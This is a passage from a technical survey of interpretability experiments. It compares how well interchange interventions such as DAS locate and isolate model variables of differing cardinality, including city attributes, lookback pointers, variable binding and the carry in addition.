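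The floor also varies across attributes, as it does in MIB. On unseen objects, a mask over neurons left the other attributes intact about 98% of the time for both size and texture, so it probably changed very little. Yet its Cause score was 2% for size and 30% for texture. Much of texture's 46.5% may therefore come from pairs in which the right answer was the same before and after the swap, which would make texture, the attribute with the fewest values, look even less successful.

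A later experiment suggests that verbs do not always score lowest. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B, a newer model from Meta, using unseen wordings and mostly familiar entities. It tested only two verb attributes, past tense and singular, and reported results from the best layer between 10 and 15. Multi-task DAS had an average Cause score of 74.3% on these attributes, compared with about 21% in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Among the five entity types, only physical objects scored higher, at 85.0%. Cities, laureates and occupations, which all have fewer values per attribute than verbs, scored between 50% and 56%.

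Sun and colleagues' method, HyperDAS, scored 93.0% for verbs, the highest of any type. It uses a second network that takes a description of the attribute as input, selects which tokens to swap between, and adjusts the subspace accordingly. This flexibility is a reason for some caution, because in early versions the second network learned not to intervene on the model whenever the prompt was about a different attribute, which gives a high Iso score without isolating anything. Sun and colleagues had to hide part of the prompt from the second network to prevent this. A variant that must treat base and source alike scored only 42.3% for verbs. The 74.3% from multi-task DAS, which has no second network, is better evidence that an attribute with 986 values can get a high score.

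### More values, more rivals

There are three possible reasons to expect lower accuracy for attributes with more values: there are more possible wrong answers, more changes to learn, and fewer training examples per value. These reasons have different consequences, and the data support some more than others.

The case from rivals is simple arithmetic. After a swap, the right answer has to receive a higher probability than every wrong one. Suppose that it beats each rival with probability p, independently of the others. For a variable with m values,

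success rate = p^(m − 1)

If a swap succeeds against any one alternative value with probability p = 0.99, its overall success rate would be 0.99 for an attribute with 2 values, 0.95 for one with 6 and 0.21 for country, which has 158.

The scores for cities contradict this formula. The continent score of 69.2% on unseen cities implies that the right continent beats each of its five rivals with a probability of about 0.93. If the same held for countries, the right one would beat all 157 rivals in about one of every 100,000 swaps, but the actual country score is 65.6%. Giving each attribute its own p would make the formula fit, but then the number of rivals would no longer predict the score.

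Independence is the unrealistic assumption, because all the comparisons involve the same right answer. If a swap gives "France" a very high probability, "France" outranks all of "Belgium", "Peru" and "Japan". If the swap fails to transfer the country at all, the base city's country will usually outrank "France". Most rivals are also irrelevant to any one swap. A language model always chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, even for a question with two possible values, and nearly all of them have negligible probability.

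Zheng and Achanta (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, replace the fixed p with one that varies from case to case. They study classifiers that give every class a score and choose the highest. If the classes are random draws from a large population and the classifier learns each class's score separately, the expected accuracy with k classes is

accuracy = E[U^(k − 1)]

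Here U is the probability, in a given case, that the right class beats one randomly chosen rival, and E is the average over cases. *How many faces can be recognized?* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2016), an earlier version of the work, calls the distribution of U the conditional accuracy distribution.

Suppose that U is 1 in half of cases and 0.98 in the other half, so its average is still 0.99. With 6 values the accuracy is still 0.95, but with 158 it is 0.52 instead of 0.21, because the cases where U is 1 succeed regardless of the number of rivals. Adding classes still can't raise accuracy, but how fast accuracy falls depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across cases. The theory fits language models only loosely, since countries are not random draws and a model does not learn a separate score for each country.

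Swaps do seem to vary in difficulty in this way. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a small model trained to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". At one site, DAS found a subspace for the final answer with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 78%. Sorting the inputs by which swaps worked produced two groups, according to whether "A and B" is true. Swaps nearly always succeeded within a group but often failed between groups, so the 22% of failures had a common cause.

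Success can also vary between values of the same variable, even though each has the same number of alternatives. In *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) applied RAVEL's scores and its two tests to the categories that things belong to, such as "city" for Amsterdam and "country" for Australia. They studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using 54 categories for individual things and 39 for the broader classes to which concepts belong. Their results varied substantially between categories.

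### More values, more changes to learn

A variable with m values has m × (m − 1) possible changes from one value to another. Texture has 2 such changes, continent has 30, country has 24,806, and a verb's past tense has 971,210. If training had to cover each change separately, no realistic dataset would be large enough for country or past tense.

In the ideal case, DAS does not have to learn each change of country, such as France to Japan, separately. The swap overwrites everything in the subspace, so if the subspace contains the whole variable, the base's old value does not affect the result. A swap that correctly sets the country to Japan in a prompt about Paris should also do so in a prompt about Lima. Training then has to find one subspace in which all 158 countries work as sources.

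Coverage of value pairs could still matter if the subspace misses part of the variable. The base vector would keep a trace of its old value outside the subspace, and the outcome would depend on how that trace combines with the new value. Changing France to Belgium might work even if changing France to Japan does not, in which case examples of one change would provide little information about the other.

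In a rough test based on the training sets of Sun and colleagues, thin coverage of the possible changes did not prevent a high score for verbs. For the past tense, they used 34,043 pairs that call for a change, which can cover at most 3.5% of the possible changes, and multi-task DAS had an average Cause score of 74.3% for verbs. For the continent, they used 8,254 such pairs, about 275 for each possible change, but the average for city attributes was only 55.8%. Sun and colleagues don't report separate scores for each city attribute, so the continent itself may have scored higher than that average.

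### Values missing from the training data

Attributes with more values also have fewer examples of each value. Huang and colleagues used 800 cities, so they trained on about 400 for the test on unseen entities. If the 800 cities include every value in the full dataset, that averages 67 cities per continent, 2.5 per country and 1.3 per longitude. Cities are spread unevenly across countries, so some countries in the test probably had no city in training. Verbs are the extreme case, because the value for an unseen verb never appeared in training.

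A probe cannot predict a value that is missing from its training data, as its 0% accuracy on the past tense of new verbs showed. On unseen entities, its accuracy is only 13% for longitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year, compared with 96% for continent. Across all 23 attributes, the rank correlation between the number of values and probe accuracy is −0.77, much stronger than the −0.53 for swaps.

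A swap can work for values that were not in its training data, because it only copies part of a vector and the model's later layers turn that into a word. This is how plain DAS could produce the right past tense for 92.0% of unseen verbs. Multi-task DAS has the same advantage to a lesser degree. It changes the longitude of unseen cities 46.0% of the time, although the probe identifies only 13%, and it changes the pronunciation of unseen verbs 25.0% of the time, where the probe scores 0%. For objects' sizes, however, the probe is right 86% of the time and the swap succeeds only 19.5% of the time. The city comparison mixes layers, since the probe is at layer 7 and the swap at layer 16, but the verb and object comparisons use layer 7 for both.

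Values missing from training do not seem to explain the gap between attributes with few and many values, because the gap does not shrink when every entity also appears in training. The two groups' mean Cause scores are 24 points apart on unseen entities and 26 points apart on unseen wordings, where training includes all the entities. Familiar entities raise both groups' scores by about 15 points.

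The score for an individual attribute can depend heavily on whether the people tested were in the training data. The Cause score for a laureate's country of birth, which has 81 values in both tests, is 28.0% for unseen laureates and 72.8% for those in the training data. The information was available for unseen laureates too, since swapping a set of principal components changed their country of birth 70.0% of the time. But the swap kept their other attributes intact on only 22.4% of prompts, so the separation of country of birth from other attributes did not carry over to new people.

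The methods probably failed on birth year for a different reason. None changed it on more than 2.3% of prompts about unseen laureates, including the methods that disturbed most other attributes, and the best result with familiar laureates was 12.3%. A broad swap at the same token and layer transfers the birthplace 70.0% of the time and the birth year 2.3%, a gap that the difference between 81 and 145 values cannot plausibly explain. Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of each name, and they point out that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. The last name token at layer 7 is probably the wrong place to look for birth years.

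Training on all the entities does not always help. For the language of a city, the subspace's success rate falls from 51.7% on unseen cities to 20.0% on unseen wordings of the question.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

RAVEL allows a nearly controlled comparison between a city's country and its continent. Both attributes belong to the same cities, the swaps take place at the same token and layer, and the 6 continents are the 158 countries grouped together. The continent's Cause score is only 3.6 points higher than the country's on unseen cities, and it is 5.8 points lower on unseen wordings. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each setting, so differences of this size may mean little. The Iso scores differ more, at 92.1% for the continent and 82.7% for the country on unseen cities, and 86.6% and 70.5% on unseen wordings. This again suggests that the country is about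 as easy to change as the continent but harder to isolate, which may partly explain the wider gap in MIB, whose score combines Cause and Iso.

The comparison is still imperfect because the prompts contain different questions and the model might look up a city's continent directly without going through its country.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* contains another near-controlled comparison. It applies plain DAS to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and to ordinary additions, using Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 training pairs for each task. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. At the last token of the prompt in layer 18, the accuracy is 98.7% for the 7 weekdays, 93.4% for the 12 months, 94.0% for the 24 hours and 61.7% for the first number in an addition, which has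 100 possible values.

The answer to the addition is an exception to the pattern in these four figures, where accuracy falls when there are many values. It has 199 possible values, from 2 to 200, and swapping it in the same layer succeeds 96.6% of the time, so within the addition task the variable with more values is far easier to swap. The corresponding figure for the answer to a question about months, which has 12 values, is 85.2%.

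Some of the decline in the first series may also come from the training. The learning rate and other settings come from trials on the weekday task. That task has only 98 different prompts, compared with 10,000 for the addition task, so most prompts in the weekday test pairs also occurred in training. On average, each weekday was the source in about 512 training pairs, and each number in about 36. The subspaces also differed in size.

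A proper test would vary the number of values while keeping the model, attribute, prompt wording, layer, token, subspace size and training length the same. For the country of a city, one could restrict the dataset to cities from 2, 6, 20, 60 or all 158 countries. The two cities in each pair would need to be in different countries, so that a swap with no effect always scores zero. The experiment would have to run twice, once with a fixed total number of cities and once with a fixed number per country. If accuracy fell only with a fixed total, the cause would be the shortage of examples for each country. If it fell equally in both versions, the number of rival values would be a more likely cause.

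Another test, which needs no new training, would be to sort the countries into six groups and rescore the outputs of an existing swap, counting an answer as correct if it falls in the right group. If the wrong answers on unseen cities were countries chosen at random, six equal groups would raise the country score from 65.6% to about 71%, since one wrong answer in six would fall in the right group by chance. If groups of neighbouring countries raised the score much further than random groups did, many of the failures would be near misses, such as Belgium for France. The swap would then be transferring the city's rough location but losing the detail needed to tell neighbouring countries apart.

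## Pointers and the contents they retrieve

To name a city's country, a model must recall something from its training. In many other tasks, the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to fetch it. MIB's multiple-choice questions are of this kind, and both of their variables scored higher than any attribute of a city. The pointer is the position of the right option, and the payload is the letter it retrieves. The payload must also have a label beside it, called the address, that matches the pointer. A pointer has as many values as the prompt has items to choose from, so researchers can give it more values by adding items, without changing the kind of variable.

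### A lookback, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) used short stories to trace this process in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee". Their causal account has five steps.

1. The model gives every character, object and drink an order label, which marks it as the first or second of its type. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
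2. Copies of the labels for Carla and the cup go to the vector at the word "coffee". They form an address there, next to the label "second drink". The vector at "beer" gets the labels for Bob and the bottle in the same way.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, further copies of their labels go to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer.
4. Attention matches this pointer with the address at "coffee" and brings the label "second drink" to the last token.
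5. That label now acts as a pointer itself. Attention matches it with the same label at "coffee" and brings the word forward as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The payload is a label in the first lookback (step 4) and a word in the second (step 5).

The matching in both steps is ordinary attention. An attention head multiplies the vector at the last token by one matrix to get a query q, and the vector at each earlier token t by another matrix to get a key k(t). The weight it gives to token t is

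weight(t) ∝ exp(q · k(t) / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The pointer determines the query and the address determines the key, so the two don't have to be identical as long as their product is large after the multiplications. The head then adds information from the earlier tokens to the last one in proportion to these weights, and most of it comes from the token with the matching address.

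This arrangement suits a network that processes text from left to right. The model processes the story before the question appears, and many questions are possible. Storing labels beside the contents lets the model retrieve whatever the question requires.

### Swaps that tell a pointer from a payload

To find the pointer of the second lookback, Prakash and colleagues used a source story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea". They replaced the whole vector at the last token of the base prompt with the one from this source. If the vector holds the payload, the model should answer "tea". If it holds the pointer "first drink", the model should fetch the first drink of the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

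Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore retrieves the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56. A swap with no effect would have left the answer as "coffee", so the baseline rate is zero in both tests.

A test of the addresses used a source story with the same words but with its two sentences in reverse order. Replacing the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with each word's vector from the reordered story changed only the order labels. The answer switched from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38.

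Swapping the labels where they originate, at the names and objects, switched the answer at layers 20 to 34, but only when Prakash and colleagues kept the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer both received the new labels and still matched, so the model retrieved the same drink as before. A swap can therefore leave the output unchanged even though it alters a variable the model uses.

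The opposite problem arose in stories that also state whether one character can observe the other, a variable with only two values. A swap worked at layers 10 to 23 when made at the sentence that states the variable, and after layer 31 when made at the question. Between those ranges, a swap worked only when made at both places together, so a test limited to one place would have missed the variable. Prakash and colleagues propose that a single swap fails there because it changes only the address or only the pointer, and the two no longer match.

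The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B also used both lookbacks in stories with three characters, objects and drinks. These stories left out statements about who can observe whom, because none of the three models could reliably answer questions about such statements when there were three characters.

### Why both can be easy to isolate

The pointers in these stories have two values, while the dataset has 103 names, 21 objects and 23 words for the contents. The order labels do not depend on which of these words a story uses, so every story is an example of the same few labels. Prakash and colleagues needed only 80 training examples to select a subspace for each variable. In the test at the last token, swapping the subspace worked as well as swapping the whole vector.

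The labels are less uniform across types of text. On BigToM, a dataset of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B stored the pointer and the payload at nearly the same layers as before, but in clearly different subspaces. A subspace trained on stories about drinks therefore does not represent "first item" in all text.

It also helps that swapping the pointer and swapping the payload give different answers, because a method that accidentally moves the payload produces "tea" instead of "beer" and scores lower. Prompts about a city's country don't reveal a similar mistake, because moving the whole city gives the same answer as moving the country alone.

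The payload is easy to move for a different reason. Swapping the full vector at the last token in the late layers transfers the next word, as it did for MIB's answer letter, whether that word is one of 2 possibilities or one of 23. The swap involves no training, so it doesn't depend on having enough examples of each value. A city's country is harder to isolate because it has to be separated from the city's other attributes in the same vector.

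### What happens when there are more items to point to

Two or three items are too few to show whether pointers get harder to move as the number of values they can take grows. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested models on lists of 3 to 20 groups of words, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", followed by a question about one group. They found that models use up to three pointers at once, and designed pairs of prompts in which each pointer leads to a different answer.

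In the base prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They swapped the vector at the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer.

- A positional pointer refers to the second group, because Ann is second in the source. In the base, it retrieves "jam".
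- A lexical pointer refers to the word in the question, "Ann", and retrieves "ale", which is what Ann loves in the base.
- A reflexive pointer refers to the answer word itself, "pie", and retrieves it from wherever it occurs in the base.

A swap with no effect leaves the answer at "tea".

The reflexive pointer already identifies the answer, but it is still useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?", where the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the text. Attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea" as an address. The model can instead store a reference to "Tim" at the word "tea" and retrieve it from there.

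To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the source's answer with a word missing from the base, such as "cod". Swapping the vector before retrieval did not make Gemma-2 answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to in the base, but swapping it one layer later did, because by then the vector contained the answer.

With 20 groups, the positional pointer almost fully determined the answer when it referred to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it referred to a group in the middle. In many of the other cases, the model chose a group close to the one the pointer referred to. The pointer became less reliable for middle positions as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Consistent with this, probes showed that the vectors for middle positions overlapped, and that they overlapped more in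 longer lists.

Longer lists also make prompts longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues controlled for prompt length by adding filler sentences to the shorter lists until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. However, about 10,000 tokens of filler removed nearly all positional information from the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

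So a pointer gets harder to move as its number of values grows, even though the kind of variable stays the same. But the number of alternatives cannot explain why the decline is uneven, because the first and last groups have as many alternatives as the middle ones. The near misses suggest that neighbouring positions have similar codes, so the model confuses the ninth group with the tenth but not with the first. The lexical and reflexive pointers support this explanation. They select among the same 20 groups, and the words they refer to come from sets of 23 to 80, yet each sharply raises the score of one group without raising the scores of its neighbours.

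### How the three pointers combine

To compensate for a vague position, a language model relies mostly on the reflexive pointer when the answer comes first in its group, mostly on the lexical pointer when it comes last, and on both when it is in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then combined the pointers in one causal account, which gives each group i the score

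score(i) = w(pos) × N(i; P, σ²) + w(lex) × 1[i = L] + w(ref) × 1[i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to. N is a bell curve centred on P, and its width σ depends on P. Each bracket is 1 if its pointer refers to group i, and 0 otherwise. The weights w(lex) and w(ref) have a separate value for each position in the list, so for 20 groups the account has 44 learned parameters.

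To fit them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R and averaged the model's probabilities. They measured how similar the predicted probabilities were to these averages on combinations they had not used for fitting. A similarity of 1 means the two are identical. The table gives the results for Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) on sentences about musicians, by the answer's place in its group of three words.

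| Account | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell-curve position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
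| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Position matters, even though an exact position on its own fits slightly worse than equal probabilities. The exact version puts all the probability on one group, and the similarity measure penalises this heavily when the model spreads its probability over several. A bell curve on its own fits much better, and removing position from the full account lowers the fit in every column. The figure of about 0.95 describes averages over many swaps, not the share of individual answers that the account predicts correctly.

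The low score for middle positions comes partly from the design of the test, which makes the pointers contradict one another. In an ordinary prompt they all lead to the same group. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues aligned the positional pointer with the lexical or reflexive one, whichever mattered more for the question, the swap consistently produced the expected answer. Redirecting retrieval from a list of 20 is therefore not especially hard unless the swap changes position alone. Swapping a subspace that held only the position would create the same conflict, because the base prompt's lexical and reflexive pointers would still point to the original answer.

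### Contents with many values

Swapping a payload at a late layer does not require separating it from other information, so the swap is a weak test of whether many-valued contents are easy to isolate. A better test changes one item in a vector that also holds others.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, ran such a test on a small transformer they had trained. Each input was a program with 16 assignments, such as "k = 2" and "j = k", followed by a query for the value of one variable. To find the value of j in this example, the model has to go from j to k and then to 2. Early in training, the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56%, largely by choosing the number on the first or second line, and finally learned to follow the assignments, with an accuracy above 99.9%.

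Swaps showed that in the trained model, the number moves from one assignment to the next along the chain that leads to the queried variable. The model did not store a full table of variables and values in any one vector, and a linear probe at the ends of lines recovered the whole table at most 9% of the time. The model also kept the shortcut from early training, so when the answer was on the first line, the number often went directly to the last token. The same content can therefore take different routes in different programs, and a swap on one route will fail for programs that use the other.

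The vector at the right-hand side of an assignment holds both the number and the name of the variable on the left, much like a payload and its address. Wu and colleagues selected 10 principal components for the number, which has 10 possible values, and 26 for the name, which has 26, and swapped each set separately. The swaps succeeded 92% of the time for the number and 87% for the name. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the two variables also have different functions, since the number only has to reach the output, while a changed name has to alter which assignment the model matches later.

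Much larger vocabularies appear in McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They approximate a model's vector for a list or sentence with a formula that pairs each word with its position:

vector ≈ b + Σ W(word code ⊗ position code)

The sum runs over the words, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one code by every number in the other. The codes, W and b come from fitting the formula to the model's vectors. To change the third word of a list, McCoy and colleagues subtract the formula's term for the old word in third position and add the term for the new word in that position. In an interchange intervention, the replacement would come from a run on a source input instead of from the formula.

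They made 1,000 such edits to lists of five nouns, drawn from a set of 300, in each of seven language models. They edited the vector at the full stop after the list and gave it to a separate network trained to reconstruct the list. The edits succeeded nearly as often as this network reconstructed unedited lists. Edits to the nouns in two-clause sentences did about equally well by the same standard. With lists of three to five words, reconstruction was typically more than 85% accurate. A noun could therefore usually be replaced cleanly even with 300 possible values. However, the result depends on the separate network, so it does not show that the language models use the information at the full stop.

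The formula also suggests why a training set can be large enough even when a variable has many values. Pairing 300 nouns with five positions gives 1,500 combinations, but the formula needs only 305 codes, one for each noun and one for each position. McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations of word and position when they fitted the formula. In all seven models, the formula handled the withheld combinations far better than it could have if each combination had its own unrelated code. A training set can therefore lack most combinations and still be sufficient, provided that each word and each position occurs often enough.

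To test what a language model uses, they edited GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it performed tasks itself. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8% of the time. In a task about short computer programs, changing a letter in a list worked 99% of the time, compared with 95% for changing which of two functions the program calls and 96% for changing which of two lists it uses. The function and list names are references that the model has to resolve, so edits to the many-valued content worked slightly more often here than edits to the two-valued references. With only 100 edits of each type, the difference could be due to chance.

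Content was also more concentrated in a single token than structure was. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the token of the word they wanted to change, replacing the word worked almost as well as before. Moving a word to a different role, such as from describing the object of a sentence to describing its subject, worked much less often. These edits change the token's vector at every layer, which is close to giving the model a different input word. Their high success rates are therefore weaker evidence about many-valued contents than success with a single-layer swap would be.

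## Why the carry, with only two values, is hard to find

McCoy and colleagues could usually replace a noun cleanly even though it had 300 possible values, but researchers have mostly failed to move the carry in an addition, which has only two.

Swapping only the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should turn 42 into 32. The table shows what other swaps would produce and compares this pair with one from the other half of the benchmark's test, 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

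| What the swap moves | 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 | 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 | 92 |
| The carry | 32 | 82 |
| The answer's tens digit | 72 | 82 |
| The answer's units digit | 47 | 92 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 82 |

When the source is 30 + 47, only swapping the carry gives 32. When the source is 11 + 71, three different swaps give 82, so a method that copies the tens digit of the source's answer appears to have found the carry.

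Mueller and colleagues think this is what happened in Llama-3.1. On pairs designed to change only the carry, distributed alignment search (DAS) seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers. But on randomly chosen source additions they saw "a total failure", and they conclude that the subspace probably held the answer's tens digit. The benchmark's score of 65% averages the two kinds of pairs. If the swap gave the right answer on every designed pair, it would do so on only 30% of the random ones, where making no swap is right about half the time. So the corrected score for Llama-3.1, which put the carry almost level with the continent, is probably too high.

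### Three explanations for the failure

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry may be missing from the model or stored non-linearly. It may also be stored somewhere else because of how the model splits numbers into tokens. They say this splitting is probably why Gemma-2 scores lower than Llama-3.1.

The number 17 is one token in Llama-3.1 but two in Gemma-2, 1 and 7, and Gemma-2 also writes its answer digit by digit. A swap at the end of the prompt doesn't change the vectors at the earlier digits. When Gemma-2 reaches a later digit of its answer, its attention heads can still attend to the original 7 and 5, and the model can recompute the original carry. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though, because the swap also fails on random pairs in Llama-3.1, where each number is a single token.

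There is little direct evidence on whether models store the carry non-linearly. In the 2025 competition, the non-linear extensions of DAS that helped locate the country did not help locate the carry. Another non-linear method might still find it, but this result fits better with a model that has no carry variable.

### Ways to add without a carry

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Like Llama-3.1, this model represents each number below 1,000 as a single token. The researchers replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The parts they identified account for an average of 96% of the model's performance across the four basic operations. A few attention heads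 copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the MLPs from layer 16 onwards produce the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then examined the MLPs' neurons, which are internal units of the MLP, not coordinates of the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly. One of them, in layer 24, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more probable. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each make the right answer, 158, slightly more probable. They call this a bag of heuristics. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched a simple rule about the numbers or the result. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it and the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by more than 60%.

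A model of this kind can add without computing a carry. For 17 + 25, some neurons might favour answers between about 38 and 47, and others might favour answers that end in 2. Only 42 satisfies both. The range can come from the rough size of the two numbers, because it only has to exclude other numbers ending in 2. On the source 30 + 47, other neurons would favour answers in the seventies and answers ending in 7. None of that activity represents "one ten fewer", so swapping in some or all of it could turn 42 into 72, 47 or 77, but there is no reason to expect 32.

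A model that represents numbers as points on circles can also add them without a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines its size with its position on several circles, and add two numbers by combining their angles. On a circle with 10 steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2, which is the units digit of 12. On a circle with 100 steps, 17 is at 61.2 degrees and 25 is at 90, and their sum of 151.2 degrees is the position of 42.

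A carry would record a full turn on the smaller circle, but the final angle is the same with or without that turn. The larger circle gives the tens digit directly. Getting 32 would require turning the larger circle back by 36 degrees. The source vector contains only the position of 77, not this rotation, so a swap would move the answer towards 77. This account is compatible with heuristics, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 2 responds to a position on the smaller circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of such periodic features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

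A model that computes each digit separately would need a carry, or an equivalent, because the tens digit depends on the units. Researchers have found separate circuits for separate digits, but they know less about the carry. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton notes that most studies of arithmetic inside language models leave out problems with carries. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the digit circuits they had found in 2025, the carries did not adjust properly. For example, replacing the units sum in 17 + 25 with the 7 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 37, because the carry disappears. If the tens digit stays at 4, the answer is 47.

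The best evidence for a carry in this group comes from the mistakes that models make. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) starts from the rule for one digit of a sum:

digit = (sum of the column's digits + incoming carry) mod 10

In 17 + 25, the tens digit is the column sum 3 plus the carry 1, which gives 4. If a model answers 32, its tens digit is one too low, and if it added the column correctly, its internal carry must have been 0 instead of 1. A successful carry swap should produce this same wrong answer. A digit that is one too high would likewise point to an extra carry. The geometry of the errors partly fits this reading. Errors in which the model still has the right column sum lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while other errors are scattered more widely.

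The inference assumes that the model computes its digits by this rule. A model without a separate carry would also make mistakes near the boundary between neighbouring digits if it placed the sum slightly wrongly on a curve. If there is a carry, a swap that pushes the vector across the boundary from 4 to 3 should give 32. Such a carry would not always have two values, because adding three numbers in a column can produce a carry of 0, 1 or 2.

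### When the model writes out its working

A model that solves an addition step by step in writing might have a clearer carry, since it often states the carry in its text. Dalton tested this with Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at two stages of training. The earlier version had learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), and the final version had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

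Linear probes read the incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with 71% accuracy in the earlier version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would give 57%. Two thirds of the way through the written working, accuracy fell to 57% and 61%. These accuracies are modest for a variable with two values, although each probe had fewer than 200 training problems. They would also be unsurprising in a model that adds without using a carry, because any vector that contains both numbers contains enough information to compute the carry.

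Dalton did the swaps with Boundless DAS, which learns both the size and the direction of the subspace, on pairs of four-digit additions. The two additions in a pair had opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column. Dalton chose them so that changing this carry should alter only one digit of the answer and not the carry out of that column. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing settings and 64 for the final test. Dalton tried four layers and two places in the working, and layer 7 just before the calculation of the column did best in both versions.

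| Result | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the subspace, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The predicted answer always differs from the original one, so a swap that changes nothing would score zero. In the earlier version, the swap succeeded on one pair and damaged other digits on more than a third of the pairs. In the final version, it changed the target digit on nine pairs and produced exactly the predicted answer on eight of them. The subspace may contain something related to the carry, but eight successes are hard to interpret without a random subspace for comparison.

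The subspaces take up about half of the residual stream, but their size isn't evidence that the carry needs 2,137 dimensions, because a swap that works on only one pair in 64 hasn't located the carry. In an earlier use of the same method, described below, successful subspaces shrank to between 5% and 10% of the vector, and those at places with no significant causal role shrank to nothing. The carry subspaces did neither, and if training began with the boundary near the middle, the boundary may hardly have moved.

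Two further experiments make it less likely that DAS missed an available carry. In the first, Dalton shifted the vector along the probe's direction, from the average for one carry value to the average for the other, and compared the effect with equally large shifts in three random directions perpendicular to it. In both versions, the probe shift and the random shifts had practically the same effect on the model's preference for the predicted answer. In the second experiment, which requires no learned subspace, Dalton replaced the full layer-27 vectors at the eight tokens before the column's calculation. On 64 pairs, this never produced the predicted answer, and it made the predicted digit no more probable than a control that inserted vectors from the same problem.

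On a small sample of the models' own written solutions, the full-vector swap made the predicted digit somewhat more probable, but it affected the complete answer less. Those vectors may therefore contain some trace of the carry.

Another possible explanation is that a swap at a few tokens leaves earlier written statements of the carry in place. Dalton tested how much the models depend on these statements by blocking attention to parts of the final version's working. Blocking the step that uses a carry did not disrupt later digits much more than blocking a random step. When Dalton also blocked the step before it, which had established the carry, the final version made clearly more errors than when two random steps were blocked. The final version can apparently recover the carry from nearby text, so a swap that leaves the text alone might fail even if the model uses a carry throughout.

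### Two true/false variables in a price task

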